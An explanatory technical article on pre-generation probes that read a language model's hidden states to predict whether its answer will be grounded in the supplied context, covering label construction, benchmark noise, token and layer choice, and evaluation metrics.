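# Probes that read a language model's activations before it answers, to tell whether the answer will be grounded in the supplied context

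## What a pre-generation grounding probe is

A pre-generation grounding probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values after the model has processed a prompt but before it has produced any text. The prompt contains a question and source material, such as a passage or a batch of retrieved documents. The probe uses the internal values to estimate whether the material contains the answer or the model will have to go beyond it.

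Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for language systems that mixes questions a paragraph answers with more than 50,000 that it does not. One paragraph, from an article on the US Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1929 act to conserve migratory birds, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It answers the question of what year the Bald Eagle Protection Act dates from, but not what the 1937 treaty was called. If a model replies "1940" to the first question and "the Bald Eagle Protection Act" to the second, and sounds equally sure both times, someone who sees only the replies cannot tell which to trust. The second reply is a plausible mistake, because the people who wrote the unanswerable questions had to make sure that each paragraph contained something of the right type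 to mistake for an answer, and for the treaty question they marked exactly that phrase. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, report that language models tend to answer such unanswerable questions rather than decline them.

The *context* is everything the model receives for the task. The eagle question is *answerable from context* and the treaty question is not. Answerability is a property of the input, so it doesn't depend on which model reads the paragraph. A reply is *grounded* if the context supports its claims and *speculative* if it goes beyond the context. A speculative reply can still be correct. For example, the treaty was the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling, and a model might produce that name from *parametric memory*, which is what it learned in training and can state without the context.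 A model is *abstaining* if it replies that the paragraph doesn't name the treaty.

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, distinguishes answerability from faithfulness by the inputs each check takes. An answerability check takes the context and question, (c, q), while a check of whether an answer is faithful to its context also takes the finished answer, (c, q, a). A pre-generation probe can use only the context, the question and whatever the model has computed from them.

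### From prompt to hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors, a step called attention. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. "Activations" is a looser term for such internal values. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models that Kazei (2026) examined in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

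In most chat models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, which strongly affects where to put a probe. If the paragraph comes before the question, the hidden states over the words "1937 treaty" in the paragraph are the same whatever the question is, so they can't show whether the question has an answer. The last token of the prompt is the only position where the model can draw on the whole paragraph and the whole question.

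The model runs the entire prompt through all its layers before it writes anything, in a pass called *prefill*. It then multiplies the final-layer hidden state of the last prompt token by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B). These scores determine the first token of the reply. The model adds that token to the sequence, computes hidden states for it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The hidden states at the last prompt token therefore exist before any output does.

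That last token is the *pre-generation position*. In a chat model, it is usually part of the template that the software wraps around the user's message. A few fixed tokens after the message mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Lavi and colleagues take their readings at these tokens because by then the model has processed the full context and question and is about to respond.

Researchers who want to detect invented answers also read hidden states at the end of the reply. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, uses both positions. It probes the last prompt token to test whether the hidden states already indicate that the model may be about to go wrong, and the last answer token to test whether they indicate that the completed answer is unfaithful. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls the setting at the last prompt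 token "to-be-generated".

### The probe

In its plainest form the probe is a weighted sum. Write h for the hidden state at one layer and one position. The probe holds a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, and it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the question is unanswerable from context. To train the probe, a researcher collects prompts already known to be answerable or unanswerable, runs the model on each, saves h, and fits w and b so that p is high for the unanswerable prompts and low for the others. For Qwen3-1.7B, this requires fitting 2,049 numbers. The language model stays unchanged. Geometrically, w gives a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the probe classifies a new hidden state by which side of a flat boundary perpendicular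 to w it falls on.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to find out what the layers of a neural network contribute. The probe is deliberately simple. A classifier with several layers of its own could work out the answer from raw information in the hidden state h, so its success would show little about what the language model had already computed. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) defend their choice of a linear probe in *Grounding Probes* by arguing that it can recover only what the hidden state already holds in a linearly readable form.

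According to Kazei, probe accuracy well above a suitable baseline implies that a flat boundary separates the two classes at the probed layer, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the corresponding direction when it writes. The separation might also come from a superficial difference, such as how the questions are phrased, which a classifier could detect without access to the model's activations.

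Other methods address the same failure without reading the model's activations. The simplest is to tell the model to decline when the passage lacks the answer, and see whether it does. Another is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much their meanings differ. Rathmayr and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. A third is to have a separate checker compare the finished answer with the context. This checks the actual claims, but only after the model has written them. The probe needs no extra text from the model, but it does need access to the hidden states, which commercial interfaces normally don't expose.

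The "Grounding Probe" that Rathmayr and colleagues built has a similar name and is also a linear probe on hidden states, but it checks finished responses. A second model processes the context, the question and the completed response, and the probe reads that model's hidden states.

### Reading the scores

Evaluations of these probes usually treat "unanswerable" as the positive class, meaning the class the probe should detect. For example, a hypothetical test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them unanswerable, and a probe flags 220 questions, 160 of them correctly. The probe misses 40 unanswerable questions, wrongly flags 60 answerable ones and correctly leaves the other 740 unflagged.

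| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | (160 + 740) / 1,000 | 90% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 160 / 220 | 73% |
| Recall: share of unanswerable questions caught | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 160 / (220 + 200) | 76% |

The 90% score is less impressive than it looks, because 800 of the questions are answerable and a rule that never flags anything would score 80% on the same test. Researchers therefore often report a *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always choosing the more common class. In one of Kazei's comparisons, between 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals, that baseline is 73.2%.

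A rule that flags every question can get an F1 of 67% without distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This happens when the test set has equal numbers of each, as is common and as in Lavi and colleagues' tests, because the rule then has 100% recall and 50% precision. For that reason they also report macro-average F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores computed with each class as the positive one. The same rule scores 33% on that measure.

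All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score a question must reach for the probe to flag it. Lavi and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the threshold that came closest to flagging every unanswerable question and no answerable ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn unanswerable question scores above a randomly drawn answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The invented test contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the probe ranks 144,000 of them correctly.

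Rathmayr and colleagues use AUROC to compare methods whose scores run on different scales, because it needs no threshold. But AUROC can overstate how well a probe works in practice. A probe may rank questions well and still flag the wrong ones because its threshold suits a different dataset. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the positive class is. Suppose the invented probe keeps its recall of 80% and its false-alarm rate of 7.5%, but only 20 questions in 1,000 are unanswerable. It catches 16 of them and raises about 74 false alarms. Precision falls from 73% to roughly 18%, although the probe ranks questions as well as before. Anyone who plans to act on the flags needs to know the precision at the rate of unanswerable questions the system will receive in use, which a balanced benchmark doesn't measure.

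Researchers can compute any of these measures on held-out questions from the training dataset or on a dataset, domain or prompt format not used to train the probe. Performance in the second case is called *transfer*.

### Where the idea came from

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether a model represents that a question is unanswerable even while it invents an answer. If a model that makes up a treaty name has no internal trace that the name is missing from the paragraph, no probe can help. But if the trace exists and doesn't show in the reply, a classifier might still detect it.

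They took three instruction-tuned models of 11 to 30 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. For each pairing, they ran the model on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples and fitted the logistic regression given above to the final-layer hidden state of the first generated token. That position is at most one step from the pre-generation position that later work adopted. They ran everything twice, with a plain prompt and with one that mentioned the option of declining, to see whether the trace depended on the hint. As a control, they fitted the same classifier to the model's initial embeddings, which do not yet reflect the surrounding text and so should contain no information about whether a passage answers a question.

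In a self-published 2026 record, Scott Seto applied the idea to agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, call tools, and feed the results back into their own prompts. A speculative statement does more damage here than in a single exchange, because once it enters the prompt alongside retrieved documents and tool outputs, it looks like supplied material at the next step. Seto therefore proposed an auditor, a small neural network that reads the model's activations and classifies each output as grounded or speculative before the output enters the context.

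The more useful part of the proposal is its labeling method. Seto labels each question by whether the context answers it or the model must extrapolate. Nobody has to grade replies, because whoever assembles the prompt can control what is in it. But the label describes the prompt, while the auditor's verdict is about the output. A model can misread a paragraph that contains the answer, or decline to answer when the paragraph doesn't contain it. In both cases, a probe that has learned its labels perfectly will misjudge the reply.

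## Deciding what counts as answerable from context

A probe learns to reproduce its training labels, so the meaning of its score depends on what those labels measure. Researchers who want to predict ungrounded answers have labelled three different things, sometimes under the same name. *Answerability* is whether the context contains the answer, *source* is whether the model takes its answer from the context or from parametric memory, and *correctness* is whether the answer is true. The three labels tend to agree on easy questions, so researchers can train a probe for one and unknowingly report it as another.

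### One passage about a bridge

Suppose the context is a short passage that says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. A user asks when the bridge opened, and the model replies "1932". The question is answerable from the context, and the reply is grounded and correct. But we don't know whether the model took the date from the passage, because the date is famous enough that the model could have produced it without the passage.

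The user then asks who designed the bridge. The context doesn't say, so any name the model gives is speculative. If it replies "John Bradfield", it has recalled something roughly true. Bradfield was the government engineer who ran the project, but histories share the credit with Ralph Freeman, the contractor's consulting engineer, and the reply would be wrong under an answer key that lists only Freeman. If the model replies "Gustave Eiffel", it has made the answer up. Even if the same model gave both replies on different runs, a probe at the pre-generation position couldn't separate them, because the same prompt would produce the same hidden state.

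Next, someone changes the date in the passage to 1938 and asks again when the bridge opened. The question is still answerable from context, and "1938" is now a grounded reply even though it is false. "1932" is true but speculative, and it must come from the model's memory because the passage no longer contains that date. Probes for source depend on such conflicts, because when the model already knows the fact, its memory and an unedited passage usually supply the same answer.

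| Date in passage | Question | Reply | Answerable from context? | Reply is | Source | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | When did it open? | 1932 | Yes | Grounded | Context or memory | Yes |
| 1932 | Who designed it? | John Bradfield | No | Speculative | Memory | Yes, on most keys |
| 1932 | Who designed it? | Gustave Eiffel | No | Speculative | Neither | No |
| 1938 | When did it open? | 1938 | Yes | Grounded | Context | No |
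| 1938 | When did it open? | 1932 | Yes | Speculative | Memory | Yes |

The right label depends on what the probe is used for. A help desk that must answer from this year's refund policy needs a warning whenever the policy document lacks the answer, even if the model could recall one, because the recalled rule may be last year's. In a quiz app, answers only have to be correct, so recalled ones are acceptable.

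### Predicting correctness without a context

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly. They tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions with no passage attached, such as which country the town of Hungerford is in. They saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, and labelled each question by whether that model's own answer matched the answer key. The probe subtracts the average hidden state for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right, then scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

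Probes trained on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on held-out trivia, depending on the model, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on the question text alone, converted into numbers by a separate model. The classifier outperformed the probe on trivia for five of the six models, so much of what makes trivia hard can be detected from the question itself. The probe outperformed the classifier on most of the other factual datasets, which supports their claim that the activations also carry information about what the particular model can answer.

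This probe is poorly suited to detecting grounding, though, because no prompt in the experiment contained source material. Every answer was speculative, and the probe learned to tell good recall from bad. Given the bridge passage and the question about its designer, such a probe could reasonably predict success. The labels are also specific to each model. On the questions about cities, accuracy ranged from 46% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, so many questions must have opposite labels for different models, whereas a label for answerability does not depend on the model. "I don't know" also counted as a wrong answer, so the labels do not separate honest abstention from invention.

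Datasets within a single collection can also test for different things. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on five answerability datasets. One consists of equations, and its unanswerable questions lack information in the context. For example, given n = 17 and u = 38, the model has to compute n times t, but t has no value. Another dataset pairs a two-sentence passage mentioning an article about the actor Gerard Butler with a question about whether the model knows his age, and labels it "answerable". The same passage with the name Tania Scott is labeled "unanswerable". Neither passage gives an age, so the labels depend on what the model is likely to have memorized. A probe that is good at detecting what the context lacks could therefore fail on this dataset.

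### How researchers build the label sets

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, like the one about the 1937 treaty, fit the paragraph's topic and ask for a type of answer it contains, but the particular fact is absent. The question writers could see the paragraph, so their questions are less like those of someone who hasn't seen the documents. Each question also comes with only one paragraph, so the dataset can't represent a search that returns five pages, four of them irrelevant.

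Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia article in which annotators marked the paragraph that contains the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues used that paragraph as the context for their answerable cases. For the unanswerable ones, they used the unmarked paragraph from the same article that was most similar to the question, to make the cases difficult. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. This reproduces a common retrieval failure, in which the search finds the right article but the wrong part of it. However, they labeled these cases unanswerable because annotators had marked a different paragraph, which is weaker evidence than a check of the chosen one. Choosing the most similar paragraph makes the case harder, but it also makes the paragraph more likely to contain the answer.

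Answering a MuSiQue question takes several facts, each building on the last. The dataset splits every question into sub-questions and pairs them with paragraphs that answer them. Slobodkin and colleagues joined all those paragraphs for the answerable cases. For the unanswerable cases, where a sub-question had no paragraph to answer it, they used the closest wrong paragraph instead. The resulting context supports only part of the answer, a case that neither SQuAD 2.0 nor NQ tests systematically. In both NQ and MuSiQue, swapping paragraphs also changes the wording and topic, so a probe may detect those changes instead of the missing answer.

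Even the "answerable" labels in MuSiQue can be loose. Lavi and colleagues print an abridged example in which one paragraph gives Ye Rongguang's birthplace as Wenzhou and another places a church in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou. The question is which county he comes from, and it is labelled "answerable". The printed sentences don't establish the county, so a reader has to know it already or assume that a birthplace near Yongjia County is in it.

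RepLiQA is designed to rule out parametric memory as a source of answers. People wrote its documents from scratch about subjects that don't appear on the web, and its questions were labelled from the start as answerable or unanswerable from the document. One document describes a partnership with the Greenleaf Cafe, which organises "Saturday Morning Miles" for a town's fitness programme. A model trained before the dataset's release in 2024 couldn't have learned that, so a right answer must come from the document. The same design excludes questions like the one about the bridge's designer, which the model can answer from memory but not from the context. A probe that works on RepLiQA might therefore be detecting that the model has no answer from any source, and testing on RepLiQA alone wouldn't reveal this.

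Seto labels each question by whether the context supplies the answer or the model must add it, and calls this boundary a "natural ground-truth oracle". The rule suits agents, whose context mixes retrieved documents with tool outputs that no benchmark covers. It gives the label directly when the person building the prompt has put in or left out one known fact. With twenty retrieved pages, somebody still has to check whether they contain the answer before the rule can be applied. Seto also calls a question "factual" if the context answers it, which is misleading when the context is wrong, as when the passage wrongly dates the bridge's opening to 1938. He handles contradictions with a second probe, trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one contradicts the other.

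These label sets all concern missing information that another document could supply. A question can also be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, because the answer is a matter of taste, or because it presupposes something false. The SelfAware and CREPE datasets cover these cases, and Lavi and colleagues use them to test how well a probe trained on missing facts generalizes.

The proportion of unanswerable questions also depends on how a dataset is built. In the test sets that Slobodkin and colleagues assembled, 50% of the SQuAD questions, 69% of the NQ questions and 40% of the MuSiQue questions are unanswerable. These figures don't estimate how often a working search system fails to retrieve the answer.

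### How often the labels are wrong

Some of a probe's apparent errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Lavi and colleagues sorted 100 misclassified cases by hand, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from NQ. Their probe scores a hidden state by its position along a single direction, so when the label is correct and the question is well formed, they call the error a failure of the direction.

| Cause of the error | SQuAD 2.0, labelled answerable | SQuAD 2.0, labelled unanswerable | NQ, labelled answerable | NQ, labelled unanswerable | Total |
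|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of the direction | 14 | 20 | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| Wrong label | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| Answer present but not tied to the question | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Language problem | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Missing title | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the wrong labels is "unanswerable" for a question about where in the body the ileum is, even though the passage answers it by describing the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine. In the cases where the answer is present but not tied to the question, a reader could find the right words without being able to tell that they are the answer. For example, one passage lists the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, the two party leaders and the two whips as people who get special office suites, and the question asks for the top five leadership positions. One language problem comes from two swapped letters.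 The passage is about an agent at MCA, the question asks about an agent at "MAC", and the question is labelled as though MAC were a different organisation. The missing titles are a fault of the set-up, because Lavi and colleagues left article titles out of the prompt, so a paragraph about "the city" no longer revealed that the city was Southampton.

NQ's labels are clearly noisier than SQuAD 2.0's. Wrong labels explain 18 of the 50 NQ errors sampled, against 8 of 50 for SQuAD 2.0, and they are most common among the "unanswerable" paragraphs, as expected when paragraphs are selected by similarity. The probe misclassifies about one NQ question in five, so if 36% of those errors are due to wrong labels, about 7% of all labels in the test set are wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample leaves out wrong labels that the probe happened to match. However, the estimate may also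 be inflated, because every sampled case was a disagreement between probe and label. Whoever sorted the cases therefore knew the probe's prediction, which may have tipped some doubtful ones toward blaming the label.

Labels made from retrieval records can be far worse. Benchmarks for search systems list the documents judged relevant to each question, known as gold documents, and one shortcut is to label a question unanswerable whenever the search returns none of them. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 turns of recorded conversations, using the top five documents from each of four search systems of increasing strength. A language model then judged whether the documents contained the answer. Leaving partial cases aside, the answer was missing from 68% of the contexts labeled unanswerable with the weakest search system, but from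 only 10% with the strongest.

Better search systems find the answer in documents the list doesn't cover. For example, one user asks why glucose meters respond only to glucose, and a retrieved document explains that the enzyme in the meter is specific to it. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the retrieved copy has a different identifier, so it counts as irrelevant. With the second-strongest search system, the answer in 41% of the mislabelled contexts came from a "hard negative", a document added to the collection because it resembled a relevant one but supposedly didn't answer the question. Slobodkin and colleagues chose their replacement paragraphs in much the same way.

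The shortcut's precision fell from 68% to 10% partly because contexts that truly lack the answer become rare as search improves. To check whether the judge was also too generous, Kochergin and Konovalov had a model of 4 billion parameters answer the questions. It was right 62% to 67% of the time on contexts that the shortcut rejected and the judge accepted, and 23% to 30% of the time on contexts that both rejected. With no documents, it was right 1% of the time. That figure doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge, because it was instructed to abstain without documents and nearly always did, but it does show that the right answers came from the documents. On a second benchmark, MTRAG, where human annotators had marked the relevant passages and nobody had planted hard negatives, the shortcut's precision fell less, from 72% to 50%.

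### Sufficient context

The alternative is to label each context by what it contains, which requires defining "contains the answer". *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient for a question if and only if there is some answer that is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right sort of thing, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Because the definition doesn't refer to a correct answer, it can be used to label live traffic, which has no answer key. For the same reason, the bridge passage stays sufficient after someone changes the date to 1938.

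The definition alone is too loose, because if one document gives 1932 and another gives 1938, either year is a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues therefore add that the context must support a definitive answer, and that incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information makes it insufficient. Under this rule, one false document is enough to make a context sufficient, and adding a true document that contradicts it makes the context insufficient. This suits a grounding probe because, when documents conflict, the model can no longer simply repeat the answer in the context and has to select one.

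They also allow a model to combine several facts, up to four steps in the benchmarks they used, but not to invent the links between them. If the context says only that Bob's mother comes from New York, the model can't conclude that Bob does too. It can if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. By that standard, the printed sentences about Ye Rongguang and Yongjia County are insufficient.

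It is harder to decide how much background knowledge a reader may use. Joren and colleagues treat "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for the question of which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. They count the context as sufficient if it also mentions Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille. But the reader must then know that Marseille is in France and that no train crosses the Atlantic, which the context doesn't state. Joren and colleagues exclude "specialized knowledge" that the context lacks, so their working rule must be that readers may use common knowledge, but not expert knowledge, to connect two stated facts, and people will disagree about which knowledge is common.

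To label at scale, they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, with one worked example. The prompt tells the model to list the questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and answer them one by one before giving a verdict. On 115 human-labelled cases chosen to be difficult, the verdicts matched the human labels 93% of the time with the worked example and 87% without it, a difference of seven cases. With so small a sample, the true figure for the prompt with the example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Checking only whether the known answer appears somewhere in the text matched the human labels 81% of the time.

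A smaller judge, FLAMe, matched them 88% of the time. Because its input length was limited, Joren and colleagues cut each context into chunks and called the whole context sufficient if any chunk was. This method can't detect a contradiction between two chunks, and it can miss an answer whose steps are in different chunks. The published version of their FLAMe prompt also has the descriptions of its two labels swapped.

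The Gemini judge often disagreed with existing benchmarks. It rated the context as insufficient for 55% of a sample from the answerable half of MuSiQue, even though the dataset supplies the paragraphs. Some of that must be judge error, but the judge's 7% error rate on human-labelled cases is far too low to explain it. More likely, MuSiQue accepts loose chains of inference and the judge, following its instructions, did not. In HotpotQA, another dataset with multi-step questions, the judge found sufficient context for more than 88% of the training set and 44% of the development set. A probe trained on the first and tested on the second would therefore see different proportions of sufficient and insufficient context.

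Whether the context is sufficient is also separate from whether the answer is correct. On the human-labelled cases, five models answered 71% to 86% of questions correctly with sufficient context and 8% to 23% without it. On the larger benchmarks, where the judge supplied the labels, Joren and colleagues report correct answers for 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. They attribute most of this to memory. A model also has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly, and sometimes it takes one step from the context and recalls the next. In one case the context named the actresses in a film, and the model had to recall which role one of them had played in the television series *Married... with Children*, so its answer was correct but speculative.

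Agreement between judges depends heavily on whether cases of partial support are included. Kochergin and Konovalov had two models, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, label whether each of 4,290 contexts contained an answer, using "yes", "partial" or "no". The models mostly agreed on whether an answer was there, but disagreed on how much of an answer was enough. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 over all the contexts and 0.74 without the partial cases.

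They also gave every judge documents that the search system had found for a different conversation, where a "yes" is almost certainly a mistake. Qwen3-14B answered "yes" in none of 858 cases, and phi-4 did so in 35. Four smaller models answered "yes" between 7% and 31% of the time, which makes them a poor choice for labelling. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled 250 contexts without seeing the earlier verdicts. The only human check comes from MTRAG, where phi-4 accepted 59% of the passages that annotators had marked relevant and 8% of those they had rejected.

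The judges in Kochergin and Konovalov saw a reference answer and decided whether the documents supported it, while the judge in Joren and colleagues saw only the question and the context. For the bridge passage with the altered date, a judge given the reference answer "1932" would report that the context lacks the answer, but a judge without it would report that the context is sufficient. A grounding probe should learn the second verdict.

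### A labelling protocol

The following procedure combines the safeguards above. It assumes that the aim is to flag questions the context doesn't answer.

1. Write the target down in one sentence, such as "the context supports a single answer of the kind the question asks for", and try it on the five bridge cases before using it on anything else. If two colleagues disagree about the 1938 passage, the sentence needs work.

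2. Settle the hard cases in advance. A workable set of rules counts a false statement as an answer, gives unresolved contradictions a label of their own, accepts several steps if the context states each link, and lets labellers use common knowledge but no facts particular to the subject. Support for only part of the answer gets the label "partial".

3. Pair each question with at least one context that answers it and one that doesn't. Take the failures from several origins: questions written as near misses, the wrong paragraph of the right article, a chain with one link removed, and real misses by the search system that the probe will work with. Label every one of these by its content, whatever the method of construction implies.

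4. Run the model on every question with no context and record whether it gets the answer right. Then balance the two classes so that questions the model can answer from memory are equally common in both. Otherwise the probe may learn to recognise famous subjects. Keep this record in its own column and out of the training label.

5. Show the labellers exactly the text that the model will receive, titles included. Withhold the reference answer, the dataset's own label and the name of the search system.

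6. Use two judge models from different families, and require each to quote the sentences it relies on. Compare both with human labels on a random sample. If agreement is near 93%, about 280 cases will pin it down to within three percentage points. Run the unrelated-documents test as well, and drop any judge that keeps finding answers there.

7. Give people the cases on which the judges disagree, along with everything marked "partial" or contradictory. Train on the clear cases and keep the rest as a separate test set, because a working system will meet them whether or not the probe has trained on them.

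8. Once a first probe exists, draw equal samples of its errors and its successes, mix them, and have people relabel them without seeing the probe's verdicts. Correct what they find in both groups and report the probe's score under the old labels and the new.

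## Choosing where to read the model and how to train the probe

Once the prompts have labels, a researcher has to choose which token and layer to read, and a formula that turns the hidden state into a score. In the 28-layer model that Kazei used, each token has 29 hidden states, counting the initial embedding. Each hidden state contains 2,048 numbers, for a total of 59,392 per token. A typical probe uses only the 2,048 from one layer.

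### Which token to read

The chat-template tokens after the user's message are the same in every prompt, but their hidden states differ because each token attends to the passage and the question. They all come before the reply, so a pre-generation probe can use any of them. Lavi and colleagues tried each one. Their selection procedure picked the last template token for Llama on all four datasets and for Gemma-3-12B-IT on three. For Gemma on MuSiQue, it picked the token three places earlier.

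Slobodkin and colleagues read "the first generated token", which could mean either of two hidden states. The model computes one state to choose the first token and another after it has read that token back in. Only the first state is computed before the model outputs anything. If the prompt invites the reply "unanswerable" and the model has already written "un", a probe on the second state could simply detect that the model is declining.

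It isn't clear which state the paper used. It describes the state as coming before the model decodes its answer, which suggests the earlier one, but its control experiment with the initial embeddings suggests the later one. One of the models, Flan-T5, starts every reply from the same fixed token. A classifier given that token's embedding would receive the same input for every question, so it would have to flag all of them or none. Its F1 on the paper's SQuAD test set would then be either 67% or 0%, but the reported F1 is 40%. The embedding must therefore have varied, as it would if it belonged to the token the model had just written.

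This doesn't undermine Slobodkin and colleagues' main result. With the plain prompt, the models rarely declined on NQ and MuSiQue, so the probes seldom had an "un" to detect. Yet in eight of nine comparisons, the probes scored within about one point of their results with the prompt that mentioned declining. The team also tried averaging the hidden states of all the generated tokens, but this did worse on their development data and requires a finished reply.

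*HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for language models that run locally, found that the hidden state after the answer predicts correctness better than the one before it, because the later state also reflects what the model wrote. A probe for correctness should therefore read early only if the time saved matters more than the accuracy lost. The loss should be smaller for answerability, because that label depends only on the context and the question, which the model has read by the end of the prompt.

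Researchers can compare activations from early and late positions in a single pass. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* joined each prompt to the answer the model had already given, ran the whole text through the model once, and saved the activations from every layer at the last prompt token and the last answer token. The answer can't affect the earlier reading, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

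### Why the state before output is informative

The final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token only has to determine the first token of the reply, so hidden states at this position might not carry information about the rest. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They gave models of 7 and 8 billion parameters prompts for six tasks, saved the hidden states before any output, and let each model write its most probable reply. They then trained probes to predict features of the reply that its first token doesn't reveal. One probe predicted which animal the model would choose when asked to continue a story with a new animal character. Others predicted the length of the reply, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, or whether the model would answer a medical question correctly.

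The probes beat random guessing on the classification tasks, and in chat models their estimates of reply length correlated strongly with the actual lengths. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, the estimates were much worse, and those from models without chat training had almost no correlation with the actual lengths.

Dong and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests two likely ways the hidden states at the end of the prompt could come to hold information about the rest of the reply. Later tokens attend to these states, so training can favour storing information there that will help later (*pre-caching*). The information needed to choose the next token may also happen to be useful for later ones (*breadcrumbs*). Neither mechanism requires the model to have a plan in the ordinary sense. A probe could also estimate length from the kind of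 request, since a request for an essay usually gets a longer reply than a request for a date. Comparing probes with random guessing doesn't rule that out, and Dong and colleagues leave open whether the states their probes read influence the reply.

To estimate answerability, a grounding probe only needs the hidden state to reflect how the question relates to the passage. It needs information about the coming reply only if it is meant to predict whether that reply will be speculative.

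For the animal and medical tasks, Dong and colleagues also applied their probes later in the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again toward the end. So if the prediction is needed before the reply ends, reading the activations a few tokens into the reply may be worse than reading them before it starts.

### Which layer to read

Lavi and colleagues' procedure selected layers near the middle of both models, while Slobodkin and colleagues used the last layer without comparing it with the middle ones. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, which predicts wrong answers, searched all layers and found the best ones between the middle and the end. The PEP layers below are medians over three datasets, with activations read before the model produces any output.

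| Source | Target | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavi and colleagues | Unanswerable question | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Lavi and colleagues | Unanswerable question | Gemma-3-12B-IT | 26 or 27 of 48 | 54–56% |
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Unanswerable question | Three models, 11 to 30 billion parameters | Last | 100% |
| PEP | Wrong answer | Qwen3-0.6B | 19 of 28 | 68% |
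| PEP | Wrong answer | Qwen3-8B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| PEP | Wrong answer | Qwen3-32B | 53 of 64 | 83% |

Lavi and colleagues explain their result by citing earlier findings that lower layers mostly track wording, middle layers meaning, and upper layers the task. But the selection method also matters. They chose the layer where adding a vector changed the model's output most, whereas PEP chose the layer where a probe predicted best. A probe can predict well from a layer where adding a vector has little effect. The two also predicted different things, so we can't tell from the table which difference explains why their best layers differ.

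The choice of layer mattered more in some studies than in others. Dong and colleagues found that probes for whether an answer would be correct worked about equally well at all but the first few layers. Heindrich and colleagues tested answerability probes at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 and got generally worse results at layer 20. A sensible search would cover every layer from about the middle onward, which adds little work because one run of the model produces the activations for all of these layers.

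### Sweeping layers without using the test data

A *layer sweep* trains a separate probe at each layer and compares their scores. The comparison needs held-out data, because a linear probe can fit its training data perfectly without finding a real pattern. If a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and there are fewer than 2,048 training examples, the probe can almost always separate the two classes, even with random labels.

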